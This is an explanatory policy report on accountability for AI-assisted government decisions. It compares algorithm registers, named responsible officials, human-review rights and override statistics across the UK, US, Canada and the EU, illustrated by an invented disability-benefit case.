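# Public accountability for government AI: disclosure, the right to a human review, and published override rates

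## What is being asked of governments

Public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit or a visa, whose tax return to examine, which premises to inspect and which family a child-protection worker should visit. Often the software supplies a score, a summary or a draft, and an official decides after seeing it. US federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", as the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

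Proposals for making agencies answer to the public for AI-assisted decisions usually call for three measures. Agencies would publish a record of each AI system and name the person answerable for it. Anyone affected by a decision would be able to have a human review it. Each year, agencies would also report how many decisions AI assisted, how often officials departed from the AI's recommendation, and how often a decision changed after a challenge. Whether these measures correct mistakes is a separate question from how they affect public trust.

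### One claim, from form to tribunal

In this invented example, Denise Harlow applies online to an agency for a disability benefit in March. She worked as a hospital porter until she injured a disc in her lower back, and she attaches forty pages of medical letters to her application.

A statistical model first compares Denise's form with past claims and produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to contain an error or fraud. Her score is high, perhaps because she has moved house twice in a year, so the agency holds the claim for extra checks. The score doesn't determine whether she is entitled to the benefit, but the checks delay her claim by seven weeks and require a second round of paperwork. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a similar model. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the model selects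 claims to Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, for review, and staff will make all the decisions.

A language model then condenses the forty pages into one. Her consultant wrote that she cannot walk more than 20 metres without stopping, but the figure in the summary is 200. Errors also occur in summaries in live use. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, gives officials who decide asylum claims AI summaries of the applicants' interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and failed 45. The ministry does not tell applicants about the summaries or show them the text. It has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 failures might have changed a decision. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the UK public sector, described a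 social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary was badly wrong, and her client might have ended up with the wrong care plan if she had not read it through.

Another tool drafts a refusal from the summary of Denise's letters. The Department for Education has a similar but milder tool, the *Correspondence Drafter*, which produces replies to outside enquiries that staff can adapt before sending.

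Paul Teague, the official who decides, has the score, the summary and the draft on his screen, with the original letters two clicks away. He can override the AI at this point by opening the consultant's letter, noticing the extra zero and discarding the draft. But hers is the thirty-first claim of his day, the draft reads well, and he signs it.

Denise receives the refusal in June, with a paragraph on how to ask for a review. She asks for one, and a colleague of Teague's reads the same one-page summary and confirms the refusal. Denise then appeals to an independent tribunal. Its members read the consultant's letter, ask her how she got from the bus stop to the hearing, and award her the benefit in November.

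### What each measure is for

An *algorithm register* is a public list of the AI and algorithmic systems that public bodies use, with a fixed set of facts about each. The *accountable official* is the person or post that the agency publicly identifies as answerable for a system's use. Denise is unlikely to search a register, but her adviser might, and so might a reporter who has heard of three similar refusals or a court that wants to know who authorised the summariser. They need what Caputo calls "responsibility scrutability", the ability of outsiders to identify the official or institution responsible for an action. Tech Policy Press's *AI accountability starts with government transparency* argues that without public records, people cannot challenge wrongful decisions and agencies have no clear incentive to fix them.

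A register entry contains only what the agency puts in it. DWP's record for *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers a pair of tools that sort incoming post and look for vulnerable customers. In the field for human review, the department writes that it expects staff to assess each document case by case. This is an expectation, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring that oversight exists does not prove that it does. Finding the entry also doesn't give a reader anywhere to take a complaint. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study of Canada's federal AI register which concluded that it offers "visibility without contestability".

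*Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. The route to a human reviewer exists chiefly to give claimants this ability. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) notes that challenges also help the agency, because they expose systemic errors, and a high rate of them may point to a flaw in the system. Contesting a decision differs from seeking what computer scientists call recourse. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one, while someone contesting it thinks it is wrong. Denise qualified in March, so advice on how to qualify next year would not help her.

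Governments are also being asked to make human review work in practice. The Biden White House, in a blueprint for automated systems that is now only of historical interest, called for review that was easy to find, timely and effective. To be effective, a corrected decision had to apply throughout the automated system, and the agency had to undo the consequences of the old one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the requirement as "a credible second look". Denise's internal review fails that test because the reviewer worked from the same faulty page as Teague.

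The annual figures are most useful to the agency itself, and then to the legislators, auditors and journalists who watch it. The *AI-assisted share* is the fraction of an agency's decisions of a given type in which it used AI. The *override rate* is the share of AI recommendations that officials depart from before issuing a decision. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that are changed in the person's favour. Denise's claim would count as AI-assisted but not as an override. It would count as a failed challenge in the internal review figures and a successful one in the appeal figures.

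An override may be a mistake, so two further rates matter. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI recommendations that officials override, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct ones that they override. To calculate either, someone has to establish the right answer independently, and an agency does not have that answer when it makes the decision.

Even the simpler figures depend on what counts as use of AI. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and what proportion were upheld. The department gave no figures, replying that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That reply might not cover a model that picks out claims for a caseworker to check. A duty to publish these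 figures would first have to define use of AI.

### Who decides, and when somebody checks

An *AI-assisted decision* is one that an official makes after seeing an AI system's score, recommendation, summary or draft. A *solely automated decision* is one with no meaningful human involvement. People's rights can depend on the difference. A DWP minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the department tells claimants when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human to review it (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). An official signed Denise's refusal, so she might never receive such a notice, although she would keep her ordinary right of appeal.

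A decision can count as solely automated even when a person has signed it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks at whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to recruitment software that marks job candidates red, amber or green. A manager reads the green candidates' answers carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to a benefits office. If Teague had read some claims properly and waved others through, the same process and rules would have produced both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement, and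 claimants could not have told from their letters which kind they had received.

*Human oversight* means that an official checks the AI output before the agency issues the decision. *Review on request* means that a human takes a fresh look afterwards, when the person affected asks for it. Oversight can in principle protect every claimant before the harm occurs, including those who would never complain. Review helps only people who ask, but it adds the claimant's own knowledge, which in this case includes how far she can walk.

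That knowledge helps catch only some errors. Landau and colleagues list several sources of error: bad training data, software that misstates the law or the programme's rules, false or irrelevant facts about the individual, an official who misreads an unclear recommendation, and the mistakes that any probabilistic tool makes even when everyone does their job. Denise can recognise a false fact about herself if somebody shows it to her, but she couldn't detect skewed training data, because that requires comparing thousands of files.

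*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken oversight. Caputo describes caseworkers who approve a system's recommendation without reasoning about the case themselves, and suggests that agencies look for officials who approve faster than anyone could read or who never override. Expertise does not reliably prevent this bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. According to the same work, an overseer needs to know that she may override the system, to have trained on cases where it was wrong, to see its confidence and limits when she decides, and to face no career penalty for slowing down. If Teague's manager counts files per day, Teague lacks that last protection.

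According to the Big Issue, a DWP tool matches the health condition a claimant enters to the closest entry on a central list, and an agent then reviews the case and decides on the award. The department's risk assessment, quoted in The Independent, records that it trained staff to check the result and "not simply accept" it. Training is sensible, but staff need time to apply it, and that time is under pressure. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are worried about staffing levels at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and that one of them, Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology.

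### Trust and trustworthiness

An agency is *trustworthy* if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill draws on this distinction to argue that politicians who promise to "rebuild trust" have the wrong target. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she writes that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim".

O'Neill reasons that an institution cannot manufacture trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. Trusting also benefits the person who does it only when the recipient deserves it. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and lost their savings. Polls do not help people decide whom to trust, since they record attitudes, and many people can hold the same mistaken one. People need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust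 We Cannot Stand*, adds that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, in which people trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it. By that standard, an accountable official who answers questions is more useful than a long technical document that nobody outside the agency can test.

Systems of accountability therefore have two purposes, as O'Neill argues in the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. They give institutions a reason to perform better, and they give outsiders evidence for placing or refusing trust. A system can achieve one without the other. Suppose Denise's agency begins to publish an override rate of 12 per cent and uses the individual overrides to repair its summariser. Wrong refusals fall, but so does trust, after a newspaper reports that officials reject the AI's advice one time in eight. Trust can also rise without any improvement in performance,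 when an agency announces that a human always decides but changes nothing about Teague's working day.

Publishing an evaluation of a model sometimes lowers readers' trust in it and makes their judgment of it more accurate. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a fairness analysis of a model that refers requests for benefit advances to staff for checking. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the findings. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals, although staff then rejected their requests no more often than those of UK nationals. It also referred claimants aged 35 and over more often, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as it had expected.

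Publishing override rates can also damage the performance it is meant to improve. O'Neill complains that institutions choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and that staff then work to the indicator. If ministers demanded a minimum override rate, officials could reach it by rejecting sound recommendations. *Just AI Governance* likewise says that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading the numbers alongside individual cases.

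The distinction does not depend on O'Neill's historical claim, which is the weakest part of her argument. She finds it striking that reported trust fell over the decades in which accountability grew, and infers that something is wrong with accountability as a remedy. Much else changed in those decades, and in 2002 she herself held that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

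Each kind of researcher would learn something different about Denise's year. Somebody who reads laws, guidance and register entries learns what the agency owed her and what it chose to disclose, but not what Teague did. Theory can establish what a measure could achieve and under which conditions, for instance whether a low override rate is compatible with careful checking. An experimenter can test whether officials catch errors by planting the wrong figure in a summary, so that the right answer is known in advance, and comparing people who see the summary with people who do not. However, the participants will seldom have already handled thirty claims that day. Records from systems in use cover real officials under real pressure, but usually lack an independent right answer.

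Appeal statistics show how often challenged decisions are overturned. They cover only people who managed to challenge a decision, and *Just AI Governance* warns that a low number of objections may mean that claimants do not know the procedure or fear that using it will count against them. Case reports, such as those on Robodebt, Australia's scheme of automated welfare debts, can reconstruct how an error got past everybody, but they do not show how common such errors are. Surveys and public deliberation reveal what people want and whom they say they trust. O'Neill observes that people's actions are poor evidence of trust or mistrust when they have no choice, and Denise has no other agency to apply to.

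## What governments must publish about their AI, and what they do publish

Denise Harlow's adviser might try to look up the software that misread her consultant's letter. Whether a public list would include it depends on the country. Governments disagree about which tools agencies must list and what they must disclose about each one.

### Which tools have to appear

British departments publish records under the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), or ATRS, a template they fill in once for each tool. They must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public. According to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool has that influence if it "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" a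 decision. The model that scored Denise's claim would need a record. A summariser that the agency had built into its process probably would too, since the policy's examples include a tool that gives human decision-makers summaries of what members of the public have written. The examples exclude civil servants' ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. If Paul Teague had pasted the forty pages into a general chatbot on his own initiative, Denise would have suffered the same error, but the agency might not have had to publish a record.

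The duty covers pilots as well as finished systems. It applies to central departments and any attached bodies that serve the public. The government recommends the standard to councils, which run children's social care in England, but doesn't require them to use it.

The American list covers more tools but often gives less detail about each. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), civilian agencies report AI at every stage from development to retirement, whether or not the public interacts with it. The guidance also names twenty everyday uses that an agency can report collectively, including summarising a lengthy report, writing first drafts and sorting incoming email. OMB's reason is that so much office software now includes AI that a separate entry for every instance would be unworkable. Tools like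 Denise's summariser and Teague's drafting assistant could therefore appear as two items on a standard list, with no description of what they do to a claim.

Agencies must report a use of AI individually if it is "high-impact". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21, defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that many tools that help decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Having a human in the process does not by itself exempt a tool. Even so, an agency could argue that Teague's judgment, not the summary, was the principal basis for refusing Denise.

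Agencies do argue that an AI use is not high-impact because the AI is not the principal basis of a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that the Biden administration's rules had classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label under the new test and 32 lost it. Agencies gave the principal-basis reason for more than half of the 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time, so the new test has added uses to the category as well as removing them. But it has made it hard to check whether agencies are classifying borderline uses correctly. The 2025 inventory contains another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were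 not.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, calls the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays any part in the decision-making process.

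Canada's rule is close to the one Friedler prefers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment, or that assist the official who does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The Directive would cover both Denise's score and summary. Separately, the federal government published its first AI register in November 2025, which lists systems of every kind, including many that make no decisions about people.

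The European Union's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in a database. These systems include tools for judging who is entitled to essential public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Europeans depend on national lists such as the Dutch algorithm register, which opened in December 2022 and asks agencies to describe human intervention in their own words. New York State's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, also relies on a central public inventory of the automated tools that state agencies use.

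### Who answers for the tool

An ATRS record gives the role title of a *senior responsible owner*. The guidance says this should be someone accountable for the tool's use in operation, not just for its technical delivery. In its worked example, an invented council allocates secondary school places by algorithm, and the owner is the "Head of Education Division". For contact details, the guidance advises a team email address, because individuals leave their jobs and a named person's address invites targeted phishing.

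A job title has some advantages over a name, because a reporter or a tribunal can find out who holds the post and the record stays correct when the holder changes. But the record doesn't show who held the post in June, when Denise's refusal went out. It also gives a shared inbox, whereas O'Neill's test of intelligent trust calls for a person who answers questions. The template is more precise about companies. Departments have to identify each external supplier and explain its part in the tool, and the guidance asks them to set out the supply chain when one firm bought the model from another.

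In the United States the personal commitment is stronger, but it is made out of public view. Before an agency deploys a high-impact use, it must complete an impact assessment, which M-25-21 requires to carry "a signature from the individual accepting the risk". Before that person signs, an independent reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must comment, and the signatory must receive the comments. OMB encourages agencies to choose signatories who answer for the programme's results as well as its software. These requirements make it hard for a signatory to claim later that she was not told of the risks. But the memorandum does not require the agency to publish the signature, and the inventory has no field for the signatory.

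The inventory has a column for an email address, which agencies may replace with one for public enquiries, though some evidently didn't. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent site that rebuilds the inventory from OMB's own file, deleted the column because it held mostly the addresses of named federal scientists. Readers could use those addresses to contact the scientists, but not to identify the person who accepted the risk.

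Outsiders can trace the decision to waive a safeguard to a specific position more easily than any other US government decision about AI. Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and the officer may not delegate that power. OMB requires the officer to find in writing that applying the safeguard would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct essential work. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it by 3 April 2026. If the AI use itself is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each.

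Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Department of Energy as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver covers the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, although the department had not classed the tool as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could show how risk management is going in practice. For now, a low number of waivers is hard to interpret, because an agency doesn't need a waiver for a tool that it calls a pilot or decides isn't high-impact.

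The 2023 version of Canada's Directive assigns its duties to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme that uses the system, unless the head of the department names somebody else. The department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, ranging from little or no impact to very high and irreversible impact. A system at the third level needs approval from the deputy head, the department's top official, and one at the fourth needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

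In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed making this responsibility more visible. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommends that the assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance and submit it before the system goes into use, and that the secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, after the review.

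### What the templates ask about decisions

The three national templates differ most in what a reader can learn about the decisions themselves. For Canada, the table uses the fields listed in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the federal register.

| What a reader might want to know | UK record | US inventory | Canadian AI register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable | Role title of the senior responsible owner | Contact email only | Institution, developer and vendor |
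| How many decisions the tool affects | Free text on frequency and scale of use | No field | None listed |
| How a human checks the output | Free text | Operator training and a fail-safe, for deployed high-impact uses | None listed |
| How to appeal | Free text | Multiple choice, for deployed high-impact uses | None listed |
| How often officials override the tool | No field of its own | No field | None listed |

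The British field for scale comes closest to the *AI-assisted share*, but it gives only the number of cases the tool handled, without the total number decided. The invented council reports that its algorithm makes about 3,000 decisions a year, one for each child starting secondary school. The tool handles every case, so the share is 100%. But if a benefits department reported that a summariser handled 40,000 claims, the reader would have to find out elsewhere whether the department decided 50,000 claims that year or two million.

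In the same invented example, the council states under "model performance" that it collects figures on "the number of decisions overridden by a human" and on successful appeals, but it doesn't give either number. The guidance's suggestions for that field are accuracy measures, privacy, computational efficiency and fairness between groups. The standard's drafters evidently thought it normal for a public body to count overrides. A department could publish the count in this field without any change to the template, although the template doesn't call for it.

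The ICO's toolkit also asks organisations, including public bodies, to log when staff override an AI system. An auditor who visits the office can use that log, but it doesn't help Denise's adviser unless somebody publishes the total number of overrides.

Canada's Directive requires the responsible official to publish information on a system's "effectiveness and efficiency" in meeting the programme's objectives. A department might satisfy this with an override rate, or equally with the average time saved per file. None of these rules requires a government to publish an override rate.

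Some agencies publish figures voluntarily. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a tool to pre-fill memoranda on veterans' exposure to toxic substances with information already in their records. Military Times, citing the department's inventory, reports that the tool has helped with more than 181,000 forms, was 98.12 per cent accurate and saved an estimated 54,581 hours of work, or roughly 18 minutes a form. Most entries offer less detail. If the accuracy figure means that 1.88 per cent of forms contained a mistake, the tool produced about 3,400 faulty ones. The published figures don't include how many of those the claims processors corrected before relying on them, which a veteran would want to know. Officials at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told Military Times that oversight needs a paper trail an independent third party can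 follow.

The templates cover appeals in more detail than overrides. ATRS records have a field for "appeals and review". In the invented example, the council explains that parents have two weeks to appeal, human officers will handle the appeal, and it is likely to succeed only if the council misapplied its admissions criteria. In the US field, agencies state only whether there is an established appeals process. M-25-21 calls for human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

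Canada's one-sentence recourse clause requires the responsible official to provide clients with "any applicable recourse options that are available to them" to challenge the decision. Departments only have to tell people about whatever rights they already have, so the clause doesn't create a right of appeal where a programme has none. Other parts of the Directive do more for somebody in Denise's position. For systems above the lowest level of impact, the department must give notice in plain language, through every channel it uses to serve the public, that the decision will be partly or wholly automated. At the higher levels, it must give anyone it refuses a meaningful explanation. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

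### How full the registers are

The UK government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool its departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that it did so, and that the total had reached 125 records by 2026, with more on the way. This is real progress after a slow start, as the standard dates from November 2021. But departments could keep the promise by identifying fewer tools, because they drew up the list themselves, and the list left out their associated public bodies. Nobody outside government knows how many tools should have records.

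Canada's register is larger. Das and colleagues counted 409 systems from 42 institutions, in a federal government of more than 200 departments and agencies. About 44 per cent of the systems were still in development and 39 per cent were in production. The researchers read every entry using a framework that covers how the algorithm supports decisions, how it fits into the surrounding bureaucracy, and where officials exercise discretion. The entries contain a good deal about technical capability and efficiency but very little about the people who work with the tools. Departments seldom explain how they train staff to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify data practices.

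In one of their examples, the department that runs employment insurance uses machine learning to find cases where a recalculation would change nothing, presumably so that staff can skip them. In another, the same department uses computer vision to check identity documents for social insurance numbers "when certain criteria are met". A claimant whose document the system misread would want to know the criteria and how an officer handles cases that fail them.

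Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as decision-making that somebody could contest. Their evidence supports their description of the entries better than their verdict on accountability. The researchers acknowledge that they studied what departments wrote, not what departments did, so a department that never mentions training may still train its staff well. Their coding also depends on interpretation. One author coded the entries and the team discussed the codes, but nobody measured how often independent coders would agree. Many of the systems may also involve no decision for a citizen to challenge, because 86 per cent are internal and used to make the government's own work more efficient. For systems that do help to decide cases, the Directive already requires departments to publish their impact assessments. A determined reader could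 combine these with the register entries, but this would be easier if the register linked each decision-making system to its assessment and appeal route.

The United States has by far the most data and the most confusing counts. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before. Brookings counts 41 agencies and puts growth at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Neither growth rate measures how much more AI the government used. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had reported more comprehensively, including research projects, and that its use of AI had not changed in any major way.

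For the public, the important entries are the 445 high-impact uses. AI Analytics, in a count it rebuilt on 20 August 2026, sorted the agencies' answers about an appeal process like this:

| Answer on appeal process | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 16 |
| In progress | 78 |
| Not applicable | 34 |
| Blank | 317 |

Of the 445 high-impact systems, 128 have an answer to the question about appeals. Sixteen of those, or one in eight, have an established appeal process, and about six in ten have one in progress. Agencies answered in their own words, which AI Analytics then sorted, and one of the phrases it found was "Appeal Precluded by Law". The 16 shouldn't be read as a share of all 445, because agencies have to answer only for high-impact uses they have fully deployed and may properly leave the question blank for a tool still in development or on trial. AI Analytics doesn't separate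 the blanks for deployed systems from the rest, and it warns readers not to treat a blank as a "no". (Its introduction also says that seven in ten *agencies* gave no answer, but its table counts systems.)

Even an answer of "established" is weak evidence, because the agency describes its own system and doesn't have to say how the appeal works. Denise's agency could truthfully have given that answer because it had a review process, even though the reviewer read the same faulty page as Teague.

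Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Counting only deployed uses gives the better denominator for judging compliance. The figure covers all the risk fields, not just appeals, and dates from 15 April 2026, when agencies were still revising their inventories.

The agencies were revising their inventories because 3 April had been the deadline for putting the safeguards in place or switching the tools off. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The VA had the most high-impact uses in the inventory, at 215. It filled in the risk fields for the 90 it had deployed, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped anything that fell short, and its updated list contained one high-impact use, a tool for removing personal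 information from text. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies reclassified systems from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempts those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for an AI-powered records system. These changes may well be correct, since an AI office assistant at a physics laboratory doesn't obviously decide anybody's rights. But a reclassification made for convenience would bring the same exemption, and outsiders have only the agency's summary to judge by.

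The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates or replied to FedScoop's questions by the time it published. Homeland Security's entries include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph a person and search for a biometric match. The department had been through long government shutdowns, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept these as an excuse. Anex-Ries points out that agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024, because the Trump administration kept much of what its predecessor introduced.

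An agency's disclosures can become less detailed from one year to the next. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2024 entries explained what the department was doing to protect veterans from inappropriate uses, and that the 2025 release had less of this detail. She said the department might be taking the same care and only saying less about it, but the omission left her with "a lot less confidence".

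Agencies may disclose little when the duty to do so is weak, as in Australia. A review of 23 Australian government agencies found that only four disclosed automated decision-making, although the Robodebt royal commission had recommended in 2023 that departments tell people on their websites when they use it.

### What agencies may leave out

Agencies have reasonable grounds for withholding some information. If a benefits department published exactly which features of a claim trigger a fraud check, fraudsters would remove those features. Details of a system's design could help an attacker break into it. A supplier that has spent years on a model may not want competitors to learn how it works. Publishing also takes staff time, although the ATRS guidance estimates only three to five hours per record once a team has gathered the information. The guidance also suggests that publishing could save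 work later by answering questions people would otherwise ask through freedom of information requests.

The UK Government responds to concerns about gaming by saying that a department can usually withhold the sensitive detail and publish the rest. The department may describe the type of data in general terms, without naming the particular sources, and still explain how the tool fits into the decision. This answer seems right for most of what Denise's adviser would look for. Knowing who is responsible for the scoring model, or how to appeal, doesn't help a fraudster avoid a high score. Publishing an override rate is slightly harder to justify, because a figure showing that staff clear most flagged claims might encourage someone to risk a false claim. But the DWP published a fairness analysis of its model for benefit advances, including which groups the model refers more often, and that reveals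 more than a single rate would.

The guidance tells departments to involve security staff before they publish, but adds that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence". If the general description the template calls for would expose a tool to attack, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

The government is firmest with suppliers, warning in its 2024 policy that a broad reading of commercial secrecy would defeat the purpose of the standard. Companies that sell tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this openness, and departments should say so when they invite bids. Canada deals with the same problem by giving inspectors more access than the public, so companies can still protect their designs from competitors. Under the Directive, a department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation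 or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to do the same.

A British department decides what to withhold by imagining that somebody has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. It publishes whatever it would have to release and marks the gaps with a reason such as "EXEMPT: National security". It publishes nothing only where it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists. Under the American rules, too, a partial entry is better than none. The Department of Justice, for example, says in its *AI Inventory* that in 2024 it held back some details sensitive for law enforcement but "erred toward partial release". OMB goes further than the British policy in listing unacceptable reasons for withholding an entry. An agency may not do so because the public never uses the tool, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment.

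The exemptions that agencies claim for single entries account for a small part of what is missing. In the whole 2025 inventory, AI Analytics found 24 entries that agencies had declined to detail, 15 of them NASA's. Far more is missing because the rules exclude the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. The EU's database will have a similar gap, because authorities will register high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public. An asylum seeker will not be able to look up the tool that helped decide her case.

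## How a person gets a human to review a decision

Denise Harlow's adviser might learn from a full register entry who is responsible for the summariser, but to get her claim reopened, Denise needs a right to have somebody look at it again. In Britain, such rights come from benefits law and data protection law. Benefits law has long let claimants ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, however the department reached its decision. Data protection law adds further rights, but only if a machine effectively made the decision. Denise used her rights under benefits law. The data protection rights might have saved her several months if they had applied to her.

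In the European Union, the right to human review comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Governments mostly rely on a law that authorises the decision. In that case, the GDPR requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people, so the right to human review of a government decision depends heavily on national statute.

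Finland has one of the clearest such statutes. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority decide a case automatically only if nothing in the case needs individual judgment, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. The system must follow rules that people wrote based on the applicable law, so the authority can't use a model that learned its criteria from past cases. The authority must also offer a free way to demand that a human reconsider the decision, unless it gave the person everything they asked for.

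The United Kingdom loosened its limits on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The change is not retroactive. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The last three safeguards take effect only if the person acts, whereas under the old prohibition an agency could break the law even if nobody complained.

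The regulator's guidance on these articles is still a draft. The ICO published it in March 2026. The ICO's functions passed to a new Information Commission on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as "forthcoming" in mid-November.

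### Finding out that the agency used AI

People rarely ask for a human to review a decision if they don't know that AI was used to make it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports that people are often unaware of AI that affects them and their rights.

The law deals fairly well with notifying people about solely automated decisions. A Finnish authority must state in the decision that it decided the case automatically. In Britain, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for people to be given information about the particular decision and, along with the decision, an explanation of how to challenge it. Repeating the general wording of a privacy notice isn't enough.

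Denise would have had none of this, because a person, Paul Teague, signed her refusal. Canada's Directive would have entitled her to notice, since it also covers partly automated decisions. The American rules would not have, because none of the seven minimum practices for high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21 requires telling people that AI helped decide their case.

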